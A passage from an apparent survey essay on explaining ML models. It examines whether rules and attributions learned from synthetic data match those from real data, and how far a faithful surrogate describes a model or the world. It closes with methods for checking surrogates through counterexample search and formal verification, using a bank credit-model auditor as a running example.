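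Yang et al. conclude that HARMONIC preserved "local statistical dependencies and predictive utility" but lost the broader explanation. Their results don't support the claim about predictive utility. HARMONIC's transfer gap on California was the second largest of the five, so its rules were not only different but also worse at predicting real house values. In this case, a test on real homes would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the problem was latitude.

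### Sample quality and rule overlap

Yang et al. also measured how closely the synthetic data resembled the real data, so we can compare that resemblance with rule overlap. The results for RealTabFormer are the strongest evidence that sample quality matters. It had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the real data on three of the four tables for which they report that distance, the highest rule overlap on four of the six tables, and the lowest or second-lowest drift on all six.

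The pattern does not hold when comparing generators on the same table. The generator with the smallest distance also had the highest overlap on only one of the four tables, German credit. On Adult, CTGAN and TVAE were almost equally close to the real data, with distances of 0.06 and 0.07, but their overlaps were 0.143 and 0.600.

The most extreme case is a table called Buddy, where GReaT's average distance was 2,189 and no other generator's exceeded 0.23. Yet GReaT also had the highest overlap, 0.818, meaning 18 of the 20 rules stayed the same. A few absurd values could explain this. If one row in a thousand has a value two million too high, that alone adds 2,000 to the distance for its column. A rule that tests whether the value exceeds 50 would treat that row much as before, and the other 999 rows would be unaffected.

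Something similar may have happened on California Housing. The rules learned from TVAE's data include a longitude threshold of 179.99 degrees, but California lies between about −124 and −114, so TVAE seems to have generated homes far outside the state. The rules from its data still had a smaller transfer gap than those from HARMONIC, GReaT or CTGAN.

Sample quality can still matter, but these cases show that a general measure of it counts faults that barely affect a rule. It can also miss an important one, such as a weakened connection between late payments and default.

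### Do attributions survive?

Rule sets can differ because the learner had to choose between two nearly equivalent rules. Attributions can partly avoid this problem because they can divide credit between related features, so researchers have also compared attributions from models trained on real and synthetic data.

*FedEHR-Gen* (Bai, Song and Li, 2026) presents a generator that several hospitals can train together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and shares only the updated model. Bai and colleagues used records from five hospitals to predict acute respiratory failure and death. They then compared the SHAP attributions of models trained on different data with those of a model trained on all the real records.

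Attributions from models trained only on synthetic patients correlated with the real attributions at about 0.76 to 0.79. Squaring those correlations shows that the two sets shared about 60 percent of their variation. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution from these models would not change it. A handful of features with large attributions can also produce a high correlation even if the rest disagree.

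The better generator helped when hospitals combined synthetic patients with an equal number of their own real ones. The correlation rose to about 0.85 for respiratory failure and 0.86 for death, the highest of any method that did not pool records. This supports the view that better samples give better explanations, but only for someone who has real records to add. When models were trained on synthetic patients alone, correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 across both the new generator and a simpler one that reproduced individual features less well, so better samples can have added no more than a few hundredths.

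Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, compare the order of importance instead. They train one model on real data and another on synthetic data, rank the features in each by permutation importance, and calculate how far the rankings agree:

RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d*−1) · *A*_*d*

Here *A*_*d* is the share of features that the two top-*d* lists have in common, and *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly lower positions lose influence. With *p* = 0.5, swapping the first and second features in one ranking lowers the score by 0.5, while swapping the second and third lowers it by 0.125. This suits an auditor, who will probably report the top few features. Yavo and colleagues stop the sum at the number of features, which makes the score harder to interpret. At *p* = 0.9, two identical rankings of 11 features would score only 0.69.

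Large changes in the data may not show up in predictive tests, so explanations are worth comparing separately. Yavo and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on synthetic data from CTGAN and TVAE, covering credit-card default, census income and heart disease, and tested them on real data. Most did about as well as the same classifiers trained on real data. On heart disease, several did better, and some linear models improved by 5 to 8 percent.

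The heart disease data that gave these gains was also the least realistic in how its records were spread out. Yavo and colleagues measured how crowded the space around each record was, using its 20 nearest real neighbours. The variance of this measure was 30.70 for real patients and about 6.2 for patients from either generator. The generators had thinned out the dense clusters and removed many of the isolated cases. Yavo and colleagues suggest that this smoothing helped simple classifiers find boundaries that worked well on average, but warn that it may leave out small subgroups. An auditor might therefore get a good predictor from such data but miss the rule that applies to the rarest patients.

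### Data that obeys the rules too well

A generator can exaggerate real relationships as well as lose them. If 80 percent of late payers default in reality and 99 percent do in the synthetic table, a decision tree learned from that table may contain the right rule but make it look almost certain.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*, measured how often generated rows obeyed rules that held in real data. They took small samples of real rows, extracted if-then rules from a random forest, and asked a language model for new rows, with and without the rules in the prompt. They counted the rows that satisfied every rule, and trained a model on each set of generated rows to see how well it predicted real outcomes. The table shows the results for a disease dataset when they started from 60 real rows.

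| Rows | Share that obey every rule | F1 score on real data after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Real test rows | 25.5% | – |
| Real training rows | 31.7% | – |
| Generated with the rules in the prompt | 30.9% | 75.65 |
| Generated without the rules | 71.1% | 54.32 |

The rows generated without the rules obeyed them nearly three times as often as real patients, but they were much worse training data. Jiang and colleagues conclude that high compliance is not a reliable sign of quality. Most real patients broke at least one rule, so realistic data has to include such exceptions.

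Unlike the comparisons of rule sets, this experiment also compares two sets of real rows. Across three datasets and five sample sizes, compliance among real training rows differed from compliance among real test rows by a median of 6.2 percentage points. The median difference from the test rows was 10.1 points for rows generated with the rules and 21.0 points for rows generated without them. Rows generated with the rules were therefore not much further from the test rows than the real training rows were. The real samples could also differ greatly. In one dataset about students, 13.3 percent of the 60 training rows obeyed every rule, compared with 80.2 percent of the test rows.

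Putting the rules in the prompt created a mild bias. With 200 or 500 real rows, the generated rows satisfied the rules more often than the real test rows did in all six comparisons. An auditor who learned rules from such a table would partly be recovering the rules given in the prompt.

*Rule-adhering synthetic data* (Platzer and Krchova, 2022) describes how MOSTLY AI's generator can be made to follow rules supplied by an expert, such as that a person listed as a wife must be female and a husband male. Platzer and Krchova trained the generator on 2,000 census records and generated 100,000 new ones. Without being given the rules, it broke each of them in between 0.06 and 1.6 percent of records. When they set the probability of forbidden combinations to zero, it broke none of the rules.

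The 100,000 records obey the rules because the developers forbade exceptions, so they would look just as convincing if a rule were false. Platzer and Krchova are therefore wrong to argue that people who use these records can be much more confident that the rules are valid than people who see only the original 2,000. The full census table contains four people who break the rule about husbands and wives. Four exceptions among 48,842 records would hardly affect a tree's accuracy, but an auditor would wrongly conclude that such people never occur.

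Jiang and colleagues tested whether their language model had memorized any of the datasets and found signs that it had seen Adult and a table on heart disease. A language model may reproduce relationships in Adult's public census data partly from memory, which it could not do for a bank's private records. Results on Adult may therefore overstate how well generators built on language models work on private data.

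### Finding the faults that matter

If overall quality is a poor guide, a developer can look for the particular faults that would change an explanation. Kapar and colleagues do this by explaining the classifier that tells real rows from synthetic ones, with different methods for different questions:

- Permutation importance shows which features the classifier relies on, and so which features the generator reproduced badly.
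- Partial dependence plots show how the classifier's average prediction changes with one feature. With equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, a value near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. A value well below 0.5 marks a range that looks synthetic, and one well above 0.5 marks a range the generator has neglected.
- Shapley values show which features gave away a single row.
- Counterfactuals show the smallest change that would make a synthetic row pass as real.

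If the bank's plot for age rises to 0.8 above age 75, the generator has produced too few older applicants, and rules about them will be unreliable. If the plot is flat at 0.5 for every feature, each column looks right on its own, but combinations of columns may still be wrong. Kapar and colleagues therefore also plot separate curves for individual rows. If the curves are not parallel, the feature's effect depends on other features, which suggests that the generator got some of their relationships wrong.

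The classifier predicts whether a row is real rather than whether a borrower will default, so its explanation ranks faults in the data by how detectable they are. Yang et al.'s comparison concerns the outcome directly, but it shows only that a rule changed, not which fault in the data caused the change. A bank could use the comparison to find the rules that changed, then use the classifier's explanation to check whether the generator has neglected the cases those rules cover.

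Permutation importance and partial dependence plots can be misleading here too when features are strongly correlated. Kapar and colleagues suggest alternatives that account for the relationships between features.

### How much would two real samples differ?

Real and synthetic rules have an overlap of only 0.250, but two samples of real borrowers would not give identical rules either. Suppose that, across all borrowers, a rule about income is right 80 percent of the time and a rule about savings 79.5 percent, and that the two rules give different answers for a fifth of borrowers. In a sample of 400, the income rule is more accurate about 59 percent of the time. The more accurate rule would therefore differ between two samples of that size in about 48 percent of cases. With 40,000 borrowers in each sample, it would differ in between 2 and 3 percent of cases.

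In a decision tree, the first test decides which cases reach each later test, so a different first test can alter everything below it. The first test varied across the ten trees in Bastani and colleagues' breast cancer experiment, and even the planted feature came first in only six.

Yang et al.'s overlap figures lack this baseline. They could supply it by retraining on a second sample of real data instead of synthetic data and counting how many of the original real-data rules reappear. Repeating this with many samples would show how much overlap to expect from a perfect generator. The attributions need the same check. Two models trained on different real patients would not agree perfectly, so 0.76 should be compared with the correlation between those models' attributions rather than with 1.

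It is unclear what the "Real" entry measures. If it means retraining on the original data, then even that kept only 8 of the 20 rules on Adult and 5 of the 20 on a diabetes table, and instability would account for most of the low overlaps in the study. That reading is unlikely because the quality measurements show some distance between "Real" and the original data, but nothing else in the results rules out instability that high.

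German credit, the table closest to the auditor's problem, is the hardest to interpret because we don't know how many of the 20 rules a second sample of real borrowers would have kept. The best of the five generators kept 4. That is almost as good as fresh data if the second sample would have kept 5, but if it would have kept 18, the generator lost most of the information the rules contained about who repays.

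## Does a faithful explanation say anything meaningful?

Even if a second sample of real borrowers reproduced all 20 rules, the auditor would still have to work out what the rules describe. An explanation can be right about the model's outputs, about how the model produces them, or about the world the data came from. Fidelity measures only whether the explanation is right about the outputs.

### Outputs, process and world

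Suppose the renters in the bank's records are exactly the people who moved within the past two years. The bank's model predicts default for renters, and a surrogate predicts default for people who moved recently. The two agree on every applicant, so the surrogate's fidelity is 100 percent. But the surrogate is wrong about how the model makes its predictions, because the model doesn't use moving dates. If renters default because their incomes are irregular, which the bank doesn't record, the surrogate is also wrong about why they default.

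These mistakes matter when an applicant's circumstances change. A renter who learned from the surrogate that a recent move counted against them might wait three years and reapply, but the model would still predict default. A renter who bought a home would get a better prediction, but would be no more likely to repay if their income stayed irregular.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states the usual assumption that a surrogate similar enough to the black-box model "can be interpreted in its place". This assumption is reasonable for predicting the model's outputs for people like those already tested, but it leads to bad advice for the renter.

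An explanation can also describe a model's process correctly and still mislead people about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* describes networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral respiratory infection on chest X-rays. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

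Testing a network at new hospitals can't reveal a shortcut that works everywhere. Suppose that sick patients always sit differently from healthy ones during an X-ray. A network that used posture would make the same predictions for every available patient as one that used signs of disease. Telling the two networks apart would require an X-ray of a sick patient who sat like a healthy one. Someone could create that image artificially, but only if they already knew which parts of an X-ray show the disease.

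Even an explanation that agrees with the model on every possible input may not describe how the model works, just as a printed multiplication table gives the same products as a calculator by different means. *Reliability, Faithfulness* concludes that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but only if outside theory or evidence makes it worth taking seriously.

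### A faithful surrogate that predicted costs badly

Eshbaugh found that a surrogate can match a network closely but describe the world poorly. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model, the surrogate, to the network's predictions and another to the recorded costs. The surrogate reproduced the network's predictions with an *R*² of 0.92, but it predicted actual costs less accurately than either the network or the other linear model.

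| Model | *R*² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the recorded costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The two linear models are equally easy to read. Someone who wanted to understand insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network and fit a linear model to the records.

Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to parts of its behaviour that a linear surrogate can't express. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than another linear model. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same population, the 0.11 gap between them would have to come from the network's own error, which is only 0.13. About 85 percent of that error would then be a linear function of the inputs, and a linear correction would raise the network's *R*² to about 0.98. Ordinary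 training should have found most of that correction, so some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or from which people were in the test data.

His experiment on Californian housing doesn't depend on this comparison. As described earlier, the surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle of the income range and in the highest tenth, where the network had no training data. But the surrogate's typical error on actual house values was 38 percent larger than the network's in the middle and 9 percent smaller in the highest tenth. Its fidelity therefore didn't indicate whether it predicted house values better or worse than the network.

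Two real datasets are enough to show that high fidelity doesn't guarantee an accurate description of the world, but not how often a high-fidelity surrogate is inaccurate, especially as Eshbaugh used small networks and only linear surrogates. Low fidelity was a useful warning in his artificial test, where the outcome followed a wavy curve. The network fitted the curve almost perfectly, but the linear surrogate had an *R*² of about zero for both the network's predictions and the true outcomes.

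### True to the model or true to the data

A rejected loan applicant and a researcher studying defaults may need different attributions for the same prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) traces the difference to one step in calculating Shapley values. The calculation averages the model's predictions when only some features are known, so the analyst has to decide how to fill in the others.

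An interventional calculation fills them in without regard to the known features. For a linear model, the attribution of feature *j* is then

φⱼ = βⱼ(*x*ⱼ − μⱼ)

where βⱼ is the feature's weight in the model, *x*ⱼ is the applicant's value and μⱼ is the average value. An observational calculation instead uses values that tend to occur alongside the known ones.

Suppose the bank's model adds 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of default for each standard deviation of debt above average, and ignores card balance. Debt and card balance have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a joint normal distribution. An applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so their predicted risk is 10 points above average.

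| Calculation | Debt | Card balance |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional (true to the model) | 10 | 0 |
| Observational (true to the data) | 6 | 4 |

The card balance gets 4 points in the second row because it carries information about debt. People with this card balance have debts that average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so learning the balance first raises the expected prediction by 8 points. Learning it after the debt adds nothing, so its average contribution over the two orders is 4 points.

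Chen and colleagues found the same effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional attribution was zero, but the observational calculation gave it some of the credit. They suggest the observational calculation could help detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features.

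They argue that a rejected applicant needs attributions that are true to the model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. But this result was almost certain in advance, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. The experiment illustrates the definition but doesn't show what real applicants could do with the advice.

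Their experiment on genes is more informative. They used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients but simulated each patient's response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they assigned importance to relevant genes that the model had left out. Switching to a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes also helped, and took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

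Synthetic inputs can distort both kinds of attribution. An auditor who generated debt and card balance independently would get 10 and 0 from the observational calculation too, because the synthetic data would lack the correlation. The interventional attributions depend on the synthetic data through the average μⱼ. If the synthetic applicants had an average debt two standard deviations above the real average, the applicant's attribution for debt would be 10 × (1 − 2), or −10. The debt would then appear to count in the applicant's favour, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

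### Identical predictions, different explanations

Suppose that debt and card balance, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, are always equal in the bank's records. Three different models would then make the same prediction for every recorded applicant. The table shows their attributions for an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both.

| Predicted risk above average, in points | Interventional: debt | Interventional: card balance | Observational: debt | Observational: card balance |
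|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × debt | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 × card balance | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 × debt + 5 × card balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone with only the applications and predictions could not tell which of these models the bank used, and so could not recover the interventional attributions. The observational attributions are the same for all three models because they use predictions only for combinations that occur in the data. This is why Fonseca and Stoyanovich designed ExplainerPFN to be true to the data.

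An auditor who can query the model can tell the three models apart with one more application. If the applicant's debt is one standard deviation above average and their card balance is average, the models add 10, 0 and 5 points. A perfect generator would never produce this application, because the real data contains nothing like it.

Rule sets have the same problem. If each of 20 rules tests a feature that has one perfect substitute, there are 2²⁰ rule sets, more than a million, that make the same predictions for every recorded case. Real features are rarely perfect substitutes, but many rule sets can still be about equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (Páez, 2024) quotes a warning from Letham and colleagues, who developed a method for learning rule lists, that there may be many equally good lists and nobody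 knows in advance which one the algorithm will return.

He also describes work by Jung and colleagues on 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A checklist that used only age and previous failures to appear in court did about as well as random forests with 64 features. Their similar performance reveals little about how the forests reach their predictions.

### The case for partly false surrogates

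Páez thinks the Rashomon effect is a reason to judge surrogates differently rather than reject them. He compares small trees and rule lists with the toy models that scientists use to understand complicated phenomena. The ideal gas model, for example, falsely treats molecules as infinitely small particles that never collide, but it helps people understand how gases behave.

The comparison isn't exact, because the ideal gas model represents something in the world while a surrogate represents another model. Páez considers two standard accounts of why false models are useful in science and finds that neither fits surrogates:

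- Galilean idealizations simplify a problem that is currently too hard to solve, and scientists hope to restore the missing detail later. Restoring all the detail to a surrogate would only reproduce the black-box model.
- Aristotelian idealizations leave out everything except the true causes that make a difference. Many different surrogates can be equally accurate, so they can't all have isolated the one correct set.

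He concludes that a surrogate's value lies in what it allows people to do. Someone understands a model if they can use it successfully and correctly infer what would happen if an input were different. Researchers can therefore test understanding by watching what people do, without first asking whether the surrogate shares the model's internal structure. His earlier *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) argues that devices for making a black-box model understandable need not represent it truthfully. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan (2023) makes the related argument that black-box models themselves can succeed in science without resembling what they model.

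Páez also thinks people need an overall picture of a model before explanations of single predictions can help them. A user who changes one input at a time learns separate facts that don't generalize in any obvious way. In a decision tree, by contrast, each alternative path shows what the output would be for a different kind of case.

He argues that a useful toy surrogate must approximate the model's performance reasonably well, and that user studies must show people can interpret it. His main example is the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest for predicting diabetes risk. Developers could use the tree to look for faults in the forest. Patients could see that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco use affects whether the forest classifies them as high risk.

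### Which falsehoods are harmless?

We can sort a surrogate's errors by Páez's own standard, which is whether an explanation lets people correctly infer what would happen if things were different. Suppose the bank's model rejects applicants with an income below 20,500 and the surrogate puts the limit at 20,000. Only applicants with incomes between the two figures would draw the wrong conclusion. Leaving out a feature the model rarely uses would be similarly harmless for most people.

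Replacing one feature with a correlated one is more dangerous, though whether it does harm depends on what the explanation is used for. A surrogate that uses recent moves instead of renting is good enough for estimating how many applications the model will reject. But it is useless to a renter who wants to know what to change, or to an auditor checking whether the model penalizes renters. If the replaced feature were race, the error would hide the model's use of race from the auditor.

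The diabetes example combines a claim about the model with a claim about the world. The forest's inputs were prescriptions, demographic details and diagnosis codes, so stopping smoking would change a patient's prediction only if it changed those records. The tree can't establish whether stopping would reduce the patient's actual risk, which is a medical question. Páez accepts that surrogates don't supply causal information and describes them as a first step towards finding it.

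Engineers also know that the ideal gas model becomes inaccurate at high pressure, where the size of the molecules matters, so they can avoid using it there. Someone with a surrogate learned from synthetic data may know only that it passed a test on that data. For example, the credit-card tree that Marton and colleagues fitted to artificial clients might have seemed to satisfy Páez's first condition, even though it disagreed with the network about most real clients.

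### Do people notice wrong explanations?

Researchers often skip Páez's second condition, testing with users. He cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36 of those papers included a user study.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much error in explanations people can tolerate. The 200 participants saw graphs of invented measurements over time and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each graph A or B. Highlighting on each graph marked the part that supposedly determined the label. Participants were split into four groups, and the highlighting overlapped the part that actually determined the label by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

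Participants predicted the AI less accurately when the highlighting was 70 or 55 percent correct than when it was fully correct, with no further drop between 70 and 55. A small error may be harmless, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Less correct highlighting reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

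Two of the exploratory results pose a problem for Páez's view. Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so a test of prediction alone would have missed their misunderstanding. Participants' ratings of their own experience were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. People with faulty explanations, who most needed to know how little they understood, couldn't tell from their own impressions.

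In other experiments, the AI's answer was wrong and the explanation made it seem right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where an AI disagreed with a person's first choice. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's suggestion.

| Explanation | Experience with AI | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 76.7% | 73.3% |
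| Text | Yes | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart | Yes | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without experience were almost as likely to follow a written explanation when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people were better at judging when to follow written explanations, but they followed bar charts slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) similarly found that participants who trusted an AI more performed worse, although this correlation doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes.

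The form of an explanation can make errors easier to notice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, with 25 people seeing each type of explanation. Explanations that argued only for the answer led people to accept many wrong ones. Among the answers people accepted, the share that were wrong was lowest when explanations gave points for and against. A surrogate is usually one-sided, because it presents rules without the cases that break them.

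These experiments used explanations of single answers, or highlighting on a graph. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whole rule sets that had high fidelity, so their study is the closest to the auditor's situation. They built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. It used race and gender and ignored previous jail time and failures to appear in court, the opposite of what law students had said such a model should do.

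The researchers then asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three rule sets that explained it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court history | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First rule set | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
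| Second rule set | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Third rule set | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

The three rule sets matched the model almost equally well on held-out defendants, but students' trust in them depended on which features the rules contained. The students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes. With about ten students in each group, one answer moves a percentage by around ten points, so the difference between 70 and 88 percent means little. The difference between either figure and 9.1 percent is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

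Another six students could explore different explanations of the same model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that people can recognize a misleading rule set if they can question the model about the feature that worries them.

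## Can an explanation be checked without the real data?

Querying a model about one suspicious feature, as six of the law students could do, takes few real records. Checking that a surrogate agrees with the model for most real people is harder, because the result depends on who those people are. If the two disagree in even one small region of the input space, an auditor with queries alone cannot rule out that most real applicants fall in that region. An auditor who also has the model's internals, some real cases, or help from whoever holds the data may be able to establish more.

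### Comparing several synthetic distributions

An auditor who can only query the model can fit a surrogate on queries from each of several synthetic distributions and compare the surrogates. They may differ because a local surrogate depends on the centre, range and shape of the sampling distribution, as *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) points out. For linear surrogates, the auditor can measure the distance between the coefficients, as *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* does. For trees, testing each one on the queries used to fit the others is more informative.

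In an earlier example, the bank's model judged applicants over 50 by their savings and everyone else by their income. The auditor had to choose a single rule. Suppose the auditor now tries three guesses about the applicants' ages.

| Ages of invented applicants | Share over 50 | Fidelity of savings rule | Fidelity of income rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 18 to 98 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
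| Bell curve centred on 58 | 70% | 85% | 65% |
| Spread evenly from 18 to 60 | 24% | 62% | 88% |

An auditor who stopped after two guesses would choose the savings rule, which wins both times. But its fidelity is only 55 percent on the bank's real applicants, 10 percent of whom are over 50. The savings rule wins under the first two guesses because both include too many older people. The third guess gives a different result, from which the auditor learns that the choice depends on the age mix.

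Disagreement between surrogates is therefore useful, even though it doesn't show which one is right. When surrogates agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right, because invented distributions often share the same faults. For example, if all the distributions treat age and credit history as independent, they will all contain impossible applicants.

Repeating the fit with new samples from one distribution is an even weaker check. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, studied how many generated cases a tree needs before a new sample would produce the same tree. At each node, their method compares the best split with its competitors and estimates the probability that a new sample would favour a different one. If that probability is *p* after *n* cases and the target is α, the method needs about

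*n*′ = *n* · (*z*_α / *z*_p)²

cases, where *z*_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. With 10,000 cases, a probability of 0.3 and a target of 0.1, it needs about 60,000.

In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues fitted 100 trees to the same random forest. The trees had several different structures when each split could use up to 10,000 generated cases, but all 100 had the same structure when the limit was a million. On average, the trees agreed with the forest about 95 percent of the time, and this hardly changed with the limit, so a fidelity score would not have revealed that the explanations were unstable. On real answers from 836 people to an 88-question depression survey, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure with up to 500,000 generated cases per split. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) also found that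 larger samples made explanations more stable, but that telling complex structures apart could take too much computation to be feasible.

All 100 trees in each experiment learned from the same generator. If that generator had produced too many older applicants, then with a million cases per node, every tree would have been wrong in the same way. Agreement across repetitions was more informative for activation oracles, where it helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but it can't reveal an error that every repetition shares.

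### Searching for counterexamples

The auditor can search directly for a mistake in the explanation instead of sampling widely and hoping to find one. Suppose an explanation claims that the bank's model refuses every applicant with an income of 500 or less and at most ten years in work. A single applicant who meets both conditions and gets a loan would prove the claim false.

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, test rules with GeCo, a program that looks for small changes to an input that reverse the model's prediction. They require every changed input to satisfy the rule, so any reversal GeCo finds is a counterexample to the rule. The search treats the model as a black box, but it requires the possible values of each feature.

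They also use the counterexamples to repair rules. In their example, the model refuses a loan to a 50-year-old with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The proposed rule is that the model refuses everyone aged 50 or under with at least four accounts. GeCo finds two people who meet the rule's conditions but would get a loan, one with an income of 900 and five accounts, and one with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Adding the condition "income of 500 or less" excludes both. The algorithm then searches again and stops when GeCo finds no more exceptions.

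Geng and colleagues compared this approach with GeneticRule, a simpler method of their own that accepts a rule if it holds for every recorded customer and for 1,000 random inputs. They generated 10,000 explanations for a model of credit-card default in Taiwan, and 37.6 percent of GeneticRule's rules failed on inputs it had not checked. A sample of 1,000 random inputs will usually miss an exception that affects one in 10,000 of the inputs a rule covers.

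Two older methods did much worse on the Adult census data. About 87 percent of the rules from Anchor, which samples inputs and tolerates a small share of exceptions, had at least one exception. So did 97.4 percent of the rules from MinSetCover, which checks rules only against the people in the dataset.

A rule counts as a failure if it has even one exception, including one whose combination of features could never occur, so these percentages don't measure how many rules would mislead a real applicant. MinSetCover's rules held for everyone in the database, so they may describe the model's treatment of ordinary people well. GeCo can exclude some impossible people with constraints, such as requiring a person who gains a degree to be at least four years older.

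Failing to find an exception to a rule also doesn't prove that the rule is correct. The two methods that used GeCo to build rules produced none with known exceptions on the Taiwanese and census data. But on the credit risk data, 9 percent of one method's rules and 1 percent of the other's had exceptions, and on Yelp reviews the figures were 16 and 23 percent. GeCo had found no exceptions to those rules while the methods were building them, but it did when Geng and colleagues tested the finished rules. They attribute this to GeCo being unstable on the more complex models.

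A separate experiment provides better evidence that the search works on simple models. Geng and colleagues built artificial classifiers that each consisted of a single rule with up to eight conditions, so they knew the correct explanation. Both methods that used GeCo recovered every rule exactly. The search is also fast enough for an auditor to test 20 rules in less than a minute, since one GeCo run took about 0.09 seconds for the Taiwanese data and 2 seconds for the Yelp data.

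### Proving agreement from the model's internals

An auditor needs access to the model's internals to rule out all exceptions. Vidal and Ferry distinguish auditing, which looks for violations, from verification, which proves that none exist in a stated region.

Verification is easy if the surrogate and the model are both single decision trees. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so the auditor only has to check whether any surrogate leaf overlaps a model leaf with a different prediction. A surrogate with 8 leaves and a model with 1,000 have at most 8,000 pairs to check. In an ensemble, which combines many trees, each input reaches one leaf in every tree. With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, there are up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Many are impossible, but finding out which ones is part of the difficulty.

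Vidal and Ferry describe a way to make an ensemble smaller without checking every combination. The method first finds a smaller ensemble that matches the original on a short list of inputs. An exact solver then looks for an input on which the two disagree and adds it to the list. When the solver proves that no such input exists, the two ensembles agree everywhere.

Similar solvers can check neural networks built from ReLU units, each of which computes

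*y* = max(0, **w** · **x** + *b*)

A unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs a linear function of its inputs. The solver can therefore represent a network as linear equations plus a yes-or-no variable for each unit. Even 20 units have more than a million on-off patterns, but the solver can often rule out large groups of them at once. To check a surrogate's leaf that predicts repayment, the auditor asks the solver for an input in that leaf for which the network predicts default. Given enough time, the solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

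According to Vidal and Ferry, these formulations work only up to a few thousand ReLU units. Newer methods calculate bounds on each layer's output and divide the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Some can handle networks with tens of thousands of neurons. However, most of this research is about whether a small change to one input can alter a prediction. A surrogate's leaf may cover a much larger region, which usually makes the bounds looser and the proof slower.

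A surrogate small enough to read will rarely match a complicated model everywhere, but the auditor may be able to prove that some of its leaves are correct. If those leaves cover a region *R*, then

F(*g*, P) ≥ P(*R*)

If 92 percent of real applicants fall in *R*, the surrogate's fidelity is at least 92 percent, regardless of how those applicants are distributed within *R*. The auditor still needs the bank to report what percentage of applicants fall in *R*, but no longer needs a generator whose output resembles the bank's customers.

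The auditor can also limit the proof to applicants who could exist, for instance by requiring that age minus credit history be at least 18. Vidal and Ferry describe similar restrictions, either to a single box or to parts of the input space that contain data. One method they cite for shrinking ensembles also leaves out inputs on which the original model is not confident, but those inputs include borderline applicants, for whom an explanation may matter most.

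Such a proof covers only the models' outputs, not the features they rely on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open language models to explain closed ones, and reports that neither similar predictions nor similar internal mechanisms imply similar attributions. It recommends checking a surrogate at the level at which people will use it, so an auditor who wants to report attributions should compare attributions.

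### How many real cases are enough?

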